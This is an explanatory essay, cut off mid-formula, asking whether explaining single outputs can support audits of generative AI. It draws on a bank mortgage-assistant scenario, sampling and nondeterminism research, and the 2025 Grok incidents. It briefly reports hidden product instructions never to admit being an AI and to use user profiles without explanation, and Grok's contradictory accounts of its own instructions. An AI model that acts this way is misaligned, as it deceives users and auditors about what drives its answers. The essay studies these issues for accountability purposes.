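# Does explaining individual outputs suffice for auditing generative AI systems?

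## What must an audit establish, and what is an output-level explanation?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, code or other content on request. Those that write text run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of writing which words tend to follow others. Banks, hospitals and public offices now use these systems to advise people, and when the advice turns out badly, someone has to work out what went wrong and whether it will happen again. An audit is a formal way to do this. It checks stated claims about a system against evidence and reports the result to someone who can act on it.

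Researchers in explainable AI, a field older than chatbots built on large language models, have developed many tools that seem suited to auditing. Many of these tools produce an output-level explanation, an account of why a system produced a particular output. The explanation can come from the model, separate software or a person. Whether it would satisfy an auditor depends on how the system arrives at its answers and which claims the auditor has to check.

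### A complaint about a mortgage

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case. A retail bank deploys BankGPT, an assistant that explains mortgage products, estimates what customers can afford and routes people to the right staff. Human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. After a model risk committee approves an outside provider's base model and the training data, the bank's machine-learning team fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for mortgage support on old customer-service transcripts. Engineers write prompt templates, choose generation settings, connect the assistant to the bank's product catalogues and add filters against inappropriate content. They release it behind a feature flag, which turns it on for only some users.

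Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed the assistant's guidance, and underwriting found the recommended product unsuitable for that customer's income and risk profile. The bank's risk and compliance teams open a review to determine whether the assistant behaved within its intended scope and whether staff followed the controls on its deployment.

### How the assistant produces an answer

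Suppose the customer had typed: "I earn £38,000 and I want low monthly payments. Which mortgage should I take?" The bank's software puts this message into an assembled prompt, which is everything the model receives for one answer. The prompt normally opens with a system prompt, the bank's standing instructions, which customers usually can't see. Then come the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. The software also performs retrieval, which means it searches the product catalogue for current rates and eligibility rules and pastes what it finds into the prompt. It also adds the results of any other tools, such as an affordability calculator. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes the same step in ChatGPT, where a separate program runs a web search and puts an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content" above the results. Apart from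 what training left in its weights, the model has only this text to work with, as *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for readers without a technical background.

The model then works on one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one, and Barolo puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

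$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the system's operator can often set. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose the answer so far is "The best fit for you is our", and only three tokens can come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

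| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| variable | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| offset | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the share of "variable" is 2.72 out of 11.11. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the share of "variable" falls to 7.39 out of 62.99. If a thousand customers had sent identical prompts, about 245 would have received "variable" at the higher temperature and about 117 at the lower. The model's original scores are the same at both temperatures. Temperature changes how often the system departs from the most likely continuation but, according to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not change what the model has learned.

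Turning probabilities into text is called decoding, and it involves two separate operations. The software reshapes the probabilities, then draws a token at random from the reshaped list. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes the two and compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where each piece is as long as its token is probable. Temperature stretches some pieces and shrinks others. Top-k keeps only a fixed number of the largest pieces, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the example, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "fixed" and "variable" together reach 91%, so this one configuration setting would exclude "offset" from the advice at that point in the answer. An operator can also skip the random draw and always take the most likely token, which is called greedy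 decoding. In principle it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, but the text tends to be flat and repetitive.

The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer, or the text reaches a length limit. Because each draw feeds into the next, the chance of departing from the most likely token at some point grows quickly. If that token had a 66.5% probability at each of ten steps, a system that samples would choose it every time in only about 1.7% of answers. The model and its settings therefore determine an output distribution, which is the set of probabilities of all the outputs the system could give to one assembled prompt under fixed settings, and the customer saw one draw from it.

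The bank may not control the settings. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value a customer sends. If the bank used that model, a reviewer might find "temperature 0.5" in its code, but the setting would have no effect.

### What an audit has to establish

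In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. Their scheme covers the developers of the most capable models and excludes firms that, like the bank, deploy someone else's model. They add that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

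For the question of explanations, the most important property of a claim is its scope. A case claim, such as "the assistant used last month's rate sheet for this answer", concerns what happened in one instance. The instance can also be a decision by people, as in "the model risk committee approved this release". A system claim, such as "the assistant recommends an unsuitable product in fewer than one conversation in a thousand", concerns behaviour over many instances.

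The two need different evidence. Good records of one conversation can settle a case claim about it, but no amount of detail about that conversation will yield a rate, because a rate requires counting other conversations. The one exception is a claim that something never happens. If the bank had promised that the assistant would *never* recommend a product outside a customer's means, a single such recommendation would refute the promise, though it would not show whether such recommendations were rare or common.

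Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a system in isolation and treats the result as a conclusion about the whole. They are referring to components, such as a model tested apart from the product around it, but the warning also applies to a single answer, which is only one part of what the system produces.

### Four common explanations of an output

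*Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey and position paper, distinguishes explanations of a single generation from explanations of a whole model. It lists feature attribution, model-generated reasons and citations as methods for explaining single generations. Counterfactual explanation comes from older work on automated decisions.

**Feature attribution** gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME deletes words from the prompt at random, records how the output changes across many such variants, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model for prompts close to the original. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose the chance of "variable" is 5% when the prompt contains neither the customer's income nor the wish for low payments, 10% with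 the income alone, 15% with the wish alone and 25% with both. Adding the income raises the chance by 5 points if it goes in first and by 10 if it goes in second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 7.5 points. The wish for low payments gets 12.5 points, which brings the total to the full rise of 20.

**A counterfactual explanation** describes a minimal change to the input that would have changed the result. The customer might read, "If you had given your income as £45,000, the assistant would have recommended a fixed rate." People like these explanations because they point to something they could do or dispute. They are easiest to apply to systems that return yes or no, such as credit-scoring models. When the output is free text, someone must first decide what counts as a different result, since a reworded recommendation of the same product presumably doesn't.

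**The model's own stated reasons** come in two forms. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought, or a user may ask it afterwards why it answered as it did. In both cases the reasons are further output, produced by the same cycle of scores and draws as the advice. They are fluent and easy to produce, and a customer can ask follow-up questions. An auditor needs separate evidence to establish whether they are faithful, meaning whether they report what caused the output.

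**Citations of retrieved sources** link statements in the answer to documents that the software fetched. If BankGPT cites a page of the product catalogue, a reviewer can open the page and check whether it supports the advice. The citation is weaker evidence of why the model gave that advice, because a model can attach a relevant source to a sentence it would have written anyway.

### What the bank's reviewers need

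Ojewale and colleagues say the bank must identify the model version, the prompt templates, the decoding settings, the state of the rollout, and the approvals behind the release and any emergency fixes. The complaint also raises questions about the content of the advice and about other customers. The comparison below sets these needs against the four kinds of explanation.

| What the reviewers need to know | Kind of claim | Could an explanation of the one answer supply it? |
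|---|---|---|
| Which fine-tuned model version was serving this customer | Case | No |
| Which prompt template was active | Case | In part, if the explanation covers the whole assembled prompt |
| Which decoding settings were active | Case | No |
| Which users the feature flag let in at the time | Case | No |
| Who approved the release and any emergency fixes | Case | No |
| Which rates and eligibility rules the assistant looked up | Case | In part, through its citations |
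| Which parts of the prompt pushed the advice towards this product | Case | Yes, if the explanation is faithful |
| Whether a different stated income would have changed the advice | Case | Yes, as far as random sampling allows |
| How often similar customers receive unsuitable advice | System | No |
| Whether the assistant keeps within its intended scope | System | No, though one answer can expose a breach |

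Explanations still matter, although they have only two plain yeses in the table. Both concern why this customer got this advice, which is probably what the customer most wants to know, and records alone do not show it. Ojewale and colleagues argue for an audit trail, a time-ordered and tamper-evident record of events and decisions, but they accept that a bank with a complete trail would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to understand why the advice was unsuitable.

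Explaining an output can also depend on having kept records. LIME and SHAP work by re-running the model on altered versions of the prompt. The bank can do that months after the conversation only if someone saved the assembled prompt and can still run the same model version. Ojewale and colleagues report that in many current deployments such details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

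### The dispute

Those who put explanations at the centre of accountability start with the person affected by an output, whom an overall error rate does little to help. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats explainability as a condition of procedural justice, because people who cannot learn the main reasons for a decision that affects them cannot spot an error or raise an objection. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) starts by asking who is to blame when a model makes a critical mistake, such as an airline's chatbot giving a customer wrong information, and argues that explanations could make the accepted principles of responsible AI verifiable. Schneider adds the practical point that an explanation helps people catch fabricated content in an answer.

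The opposing view holds that an auditor needs to know what was running, who allowed it and how it behaves across many customers, and that explaining one answer establishes none of this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* concedes much of this, since it calls accountability broader than explainability and logs essential to auditing. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, a paper in the open repository Zenodo, goes much further. It requires the preserved record to uniquely determine the outcome and concludes that probabilistic systems cannot meet this requirement. The requirement seems too strict, because auditors routinely review human lending decisions even though two underwriters can read the same file and decide differently.

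Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, recommends that explanations include the system and user prompts, the retrieved context, the tool calls and the decoding settings. An explanation in this sense contains some of the records, so the table's answer on decoding settings changes from no to yes, and its partial answers on the prompt template and the retrieved rates become fuller. The other answers of no stay the same. The survey concedes that these materials "do not prove causality", and they don't include the committee's approval or the other customers' conversations.

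## What can one explained output show when the same prompt gives different answers?

An explanation of the mortgage advice covers only the one sampled answer that the customer saw, so it is not enough to support a claim about the system, which must cover the whole distribution of outputs. This is the simplest argument against auditing by explanation, and it holds even if every explanation is perfectly faithful.

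At one point in the answer, the model gave "fixed" a probability of 66.5%, "variable" 24.5% and "offset" 9.0%. Suppose the customer got "variable". The prompt and the model's weights produced the probabilities, and a random number then picked the word. Feature attribution explains the probabilities, so it can show that the wish for low monthly payments made "variable" more likely. It can't show why this customer got "variable" when about two in three customers with an identical prompt would have got "fixed", because only the random number differs between them.

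An account of the probabilities does reveal something about the distribution, since it shows that about a quarter of identical prompts would lead to "variable" at this word. But harm rarely depends on one word. To compute the chance of unsuitable advice anywhere in a 100-token answer, an auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all the unsuitable answers, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of that length. Nobody can do that sum, so the auditor has to estimate the rate, usually by running the prompt many times and counting the unsuitable answers.

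An explanation can also reveal a cause that other outputs share. If the reviewers find that the catalogue page in the prompt listed an out-of-date rate, they have good reason to expect problems wherever the assistant used that page. They would still have to count how many customers got bad advice because of it.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare answer

Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer 3% of the time. Runs are independent, so the chance that ten runs are all harmless is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. A reviewer who tries the customer's prompt ten times will therefore probably see only harmless answers, and could explain each one accurately without finding the problem.

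To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy $1-(1-p)^n \geq 0.95$, where $p$ is the rate of harmful answers. Rearranging gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.03$ the right-hand side is a little over 98, so the reviewer needs 99 runs.

| Rate of harmful answers | Chance that ten runs show none | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
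|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

For small rates, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate. The bank's customers send these same prompts every day. If 10,000 of them send the prompt with the 3% rate, about 300 receive the harmful answer.

A complaint is even weaker evidence about the failure rate than a random run, because the reviewers are examining the conversation only because it went wrong. Suppose the assistant has held 100,000 conversations. If it makes an unsuitable recommendation in one conversation in ten thousand, about ten customers got bad advice. If the rate is 3%, about 3,000 did. Either rate could easily lead to one complaint, and the explanation of the output could be word for word the same. The complaint proves that the failure can happen but barely narrows down how often it does.

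### Single tries and repeated tries

The 3% is invented, but testing real models only once per question does make them look better than they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wanted to know whether a model that can answer such a question correctly does so every time.

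The researchers first wrote new questions, each testing a single basic skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, adds that at least three of four human raters had to answer it correctly. The researchers then grouped each question with three variants that changed the wording, objects or layout but kept the logic, making 136 families of four. They collected six answers to every question from each model. The models had no standing instructions and could not search the web or run programs.

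On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under the strict score, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all of them correctly on all four of its attempts, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%, even though it could solve nearly all the families when one success in four attempts was enough.

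OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, got 97.8% of single tries right and passed 92.4% of families. If every question had carried the same independent 2.2% risk of error, it would have passed only about 70% of families, since $0.978^{16}$ is about 0.70. Its errors must therefore cluster on certain questions, which it gets wrong repeatedly, while it answers most of the others reliably.

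This makes explanations more useful than the argument from sampling implies. Where failures cluster, understanding one may help a reviewer identify the kind of question that causes the rest. For instance, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. But they could look for patterns because they had thousands of answers. A reviewer with one explained failure can't tell whether it belongs to a cluster or is a one-off.

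The benchmark probably overstates how unreliable these models are on everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. Faisal reports that even the human raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. The strict score also combines repeated attempts with changes to the question, so random sampling explains only part of the gap. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so the scores are a poor guide to the error rate of a text-only mortgage assistant. They do show that a model can look almost perfect on single attempts and still be unreliable on a noticeable share of simple tasks.

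### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

An operator might test the assistant at temperature zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, to avoid getting different answers. But if the live assistant samples, the operator is testing a different system from the one customers use. In the mortgage example, greedy decoding gives "fixed" every time, so a reviewer who tested that way would conclude that the assistant never says "variable" at that point, even though about a quarter of customers see that word.

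Suppose instead that the live assistant also runs at temperature zero. Its answers can still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are true, and the experiment measured differences in wording, not accuracy.

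The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, which also rounds to 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 plus 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A language model computes its scores from many long sums like this, and although it keeps more digits, the order of the additions can still change the result.

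The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from many users in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with four numbers, *a* to *d*, and two processors. When only one request is running, the server splits its sum so that both processors have work, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When four requests are running, each processor takes whole requests and adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in turn. The last digits of a customer's scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though nothing in their messages enters the customer's answer.

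Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and the results matched to the last bit. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given, that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce the same answers. But customers can't see or control the other requests, so the answers look random to them.

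These differences are usually far too small to change which token has the highest score. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 requests run one at a time with the same requests run under normal traffic. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. Once one token differed, the rest usually diverged almost immediately.

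*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* suggests that the effect can go beyond wording. The paper also covers changes in the number and version of the GPUs, and finds the problem worst in models that reason at length before they answer. In these models, a small rounding difference in an early token can change the model's reasoning and affect whether it gets the answer right. A bank reviewer who re-runs the customer's prompt may therefore explain an answer that the customer never received.

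### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab also proposed a fix, which was to rewrite kernels, the small programs that GPUs run, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server that normally produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version.

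Later measurements show that the slowdown depends heavily on the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by 24% to 36% on large jobs. Throughput fell further, from 931 tokens per second to about 415, when only one of eleven running requests needed a repeatable answer, because the other ten also had to run through the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels.

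Both teams found faster methods. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, which keeps the order of addition constant. It discards tokens that don't match and continues from the last matching one. In the test with eleven requests, it reached 911 tokens per second. Operators can switch it on for individual requests, and Gond and colleagues name safety audits as one use. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while it generates the answers. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels did.

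A setting labelled "deterministic" may still give varying results, so it needs testing. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running models, in four configurations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt into chunks of different sizes. Because the tests compared raw scores bit by bit, many of these mismatches would not have changed a word of the answer. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, has a machine-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the standard modes of either program.

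### Fixing the seed

Deterministic inference also works at temperatures above zero. A computer usually makes its "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request and uses it to compute a small amount of noise for each token's score, so the same prompt and seed lead to the same choice of token. A defender of explanations can reply that the bank only needs to record the seed and settings to make every output reproducible, and that randomness would then no longer be an obstacle.

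This is a good reply for case claims, because the reviewers could regenerate the customer's answer exactly. If they then ran LIME or looked for counterfactuals, they would know that any change in the output came from their edit and not from a new draw. Zhao and colleagues prove that with CoRun the prompt and the seed determine the output, whatever other requests are running. This undercuts the argument in *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* that the record of a probabilistic system can never uniquely determine the outcome. The guarantee requires the same model weights, settings, hardware, software and division of the model across chips, which a bank may struggle to reassemble when it replays a logged case months later.

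Even an exact replay can give a misleading counterfactual. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 produces "fixed" if it is below 0.665, "variable" if it is between 0.665 and 0.91, and "offset" if it is higher, and that a stated income of £45,000 would raise the first cutoff to 0.70 and leave the second unchanged. A customer whose number was 0.68 got "variable" but would have got "fixed" with the higher income, so the explanation "your income made the difference" is true. The same explanation is false for a customer whose number was 0.80, who would have got "variable" either way. Yet both sent the same prompt, and the higher income would have raised the probability of "fixed" by 3.5 percentage points for each of them. The counterfactual holds for one in seven of the customers who got "variable" from this prompt.

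Fixing the seed doesn't help an auditor test claims about the whole system. Customers don't share a seed, so if 3% of seeds lead to a harmful answer, about 3% of customers who send the prompt will get one. Replaying one seed a thousand times gives the same answer each time, so it reveals no more about the rate than running it once. To estimate the rate, the auditor has to vary the seed and count the harmful answers.

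The bank could go further and give every customer the same seed. Customers with the same prompt, history and retrieved documents would then receive the same advice, so a harmful answer would reach all of them or none. But few customers type exactly the same words, and any change in the prompt can shift the probabilities that the seed acts on. Instead of each customer facing a 3% risk on one prompt, something like 3% of slightly different prompts would always produce a harmful answer.

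## How much depends on prompts, retrieved data and updates that the explanation leaves out?

Even with a fixed random seed, the bank's assistant could give different advice if the model's input text changed, and the customer writes only a small part of that text. The bank can rewrite its standing instructions, the retrieval software can pick another catalogue page, and the provider can replace the model, all without the customer noticing. An explanation based only on the customer's message omits all of this.

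### Wording and format

An extra space or a different order of examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity and have mostly studied it to find the prompt that scores best. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) focuses more on individual answers. Prompt multiplicity occurs when different forms of a prompt give a model about the same overall accuracy but different answers to the same questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions using two prompt templates and gets 35 right with each. If it gets only 20 questions right both times, its score is unchanged, but 30 questions are right with one template and wrong with the other.

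The measurements come from *Rethinking Hallucinations*, in which Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models on eight sets of factual questions. They shuffled the multiple-choice options or the worked examples that came before the question. Where neither was possible, they used a program to paraphrase the text. They counted as the model's answer the option with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose words the model predicted best. This method involves no random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the prompt.

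Their main measure is ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two forms of the prompt lead to different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

Here $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $x_k$ in prompt form $p^i$, and the bracket equals 1 if two forms give different answers and 0 if they agree. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 34.84% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across prompt forms, but its ambiguity was 60.54%. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy (34.55%) and about half the ambiguity (31.03%).

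Ambiguity is a strict measure, since a single differing answer among many variants counts, and adding variants can only raise it. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability that two randomly chosen forms of a prompt give the same answer, and called a question stable if this was at least 0.8. If nine forms in ten give one answer and the tenth gives another, the probability is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and the question is stable. With an eight-to-two split it is 0.68, and the question is prompt-sensitive. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, were stable. Far more of the answers on Med-HALT depended on the form of the prompt.

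One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version both chose the wrong drug. When the researchers shuffled the options, the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, while Llama 3 8B switched between answers. A reviewer who saw one answer from each would have seen the same mistake twice and missed that the Instruct version's error was consistent, while the other model's was closer to a guess.

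Feature attribution could easily miss the effect of option order. LIME deletes words from the prompt but doesn't reorder them, so it might attribute an answer to "pregnant" and "fever" even if the answer would have changed had option B come first. A reviewer can test for order effects but has to think of doing so.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for current systems. The models are old and fairly small, the questions are multiple-choice, and nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases kept their meaning. The best 2026 models in Kelly and colleagues' test were much steadier but still failed some families of near-identical questions.

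### The hidden system prompt

A company's published system prompt may be incomplete. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed by users. For five Claude models, they compared Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked version. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. By the researchers' rough classification, safety rules made up 34.5% of the published text but only 8.9% of the leaked text, most of which dealt with tools. Nobody has verified the leaked prompts, so the gap is only suggestive. If the leaked prompts are roughly accurate, an explanation that relied on the published prompt would leave out about 17,000 words of instructions.

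Some hidden instructions also work against the user. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products and judged that about 40% of the products had at least one such instruction. Examples include orders to steer the conversation in a direction the user did not ask for and never to admit being an AI. Nearly all the products also had instructions that protect users, often in the same prompt.

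These two studies describe what prompts contain but do not measure how those contents affect outputs. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving six commercial models the same personal detail in different places. In one condition, the system prompt described the user as, for example, a socialist. In another, the user wrote "I am a socialist". The models then described 50 demographic groups to each kind of user, at temperature zero, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

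For each group, the researchers calculated the gap between the scores of the most and least negative descriptions, then averaged these gaps over all groups. The average was higher when the detail was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. Claude described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral summary when the user's message did so.

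The researchers attribute this to position, but their design doesn't isolate it, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user's message did not. Some of the effect, perhaps most of it, may come from that instruction. The result is worrying for an auditor either way, because a single line that users cannot see changed how the model described groups of people.

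### Retrieved documents and memory

Retrieval can make a system more accurate and still add a new source of inconsistency. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to the prompts for two of their question sets. They chose the passages with BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The models gave more answers that were reliably correct, but they also began to give different answers to paraphrases of many questions they had previously got wrong in the same way every time.

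The search was part of the cause. Paraphrases of the same question often retrieved different documents, and did so significantly more often for questions with unstable answers. BankGPT might likewise retrieve the page on long-term fixed mortgages for a customer who asks for "low monthly payments", but a page on introductory rates for one who asks for "cheap instalments". An explanation of either answer could correctly cite its page without mentioning that the other wording led to a different one. A search method that compares meanings instead of words would probably be steadier, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test one.

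A memory feature stores details from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. One experiment by Neumann and colleagues comes close to testing this, though it did not use a live memory feature. They asked the same six models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. Some prompts stated who the user was, and others only hinted at it through likes, habits and values, much as a stored profile might. The rankings had nothing to do with the user, yet both kinds of information changed them, and the hints generally changed them more.

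A user may not know that the system has a profile of them. One product prompt in Lin and colleagues' collection contains the instruction to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation." If a model follows that instruction, its stated reasons will leave out one of the causes of its answer.

### What explanations would have shown about Grok

In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a paragraph about farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer".

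xAI explained the behaviour in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording. It promised to post Grok's system prompts publicly, tighten its checks and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

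The HBO reply is a very favourable case for output-level explanation. A reviewer who applied feature attribution to the user's question at the time would have found nothing in it that accounted for the South Africa paragraph, which would have suggested that the cause lay elsewhere. Applying the same method to the whole assembled prompt would probably have identified the new instruction. Because that instruction was part of the bot's standing prompt, the reviewer could then have predicted similar replies to many other questions.

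But only xAI had the whole prompt, and even a perfect explanation would not have revealed who changed it, when, or how they avoided review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also reports a similar unapproved change in February 2025. Two such changes in about three months are evidence about xAI's internal controls that can't be found in any reply about HBO.

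When outsiders asked Grok for its reasons, it gave contradictory answers. CNBC reported that Grok at first told users it "was instructed" to address the topic, an answer CNBC's reporters could reproduce from several accounts. By the next morning Grok was denying this. The earlier answers had cited X posts and news coverage of Grok's odd behaviour, so the model may have been repeating people's speculation. Grok told Fortune that its instruction was to accept the genocide narrative as real, yet the HBO reply had expressed scepticism about both sides.

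Comparing replies worked better. Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, asked Grok "is this true?" about something from a dog show and got an answer about white genocide. In an interview published by Newsday, Golbeck said that what people asked hardly seemed to matter, and concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. The evidence was that Grok gave nearly identical answers to unrelated questions, a pattern that no single answer could have shown.

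### Detecting changes behind an unchanged name

Two months later Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had changed the bot's behaviour. The update was active for 16 hours, KEYT reported, and added instructions such as one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Users saw the same account and name throughout. An accurate explanation of a reply from the morning of 7 July would not have described the system running at midnight.

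By then xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, but Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested that it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Anthropic does put dates on the prompts it publishes, but Patsakis and colleagues found that successive versions for its Sonnet models differed by an average of 1,319 words, counting additions and deletions, so an explanation based on an earlier version could be badly out of date.

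Without a reliable announcement, an outsider can look for changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. One different answer proves little, since even at temperature zero an unchanged model can produce dozens of different texts. The tester has to compare how often something happens. To detect a change in a rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of runs needed in each period is roughly

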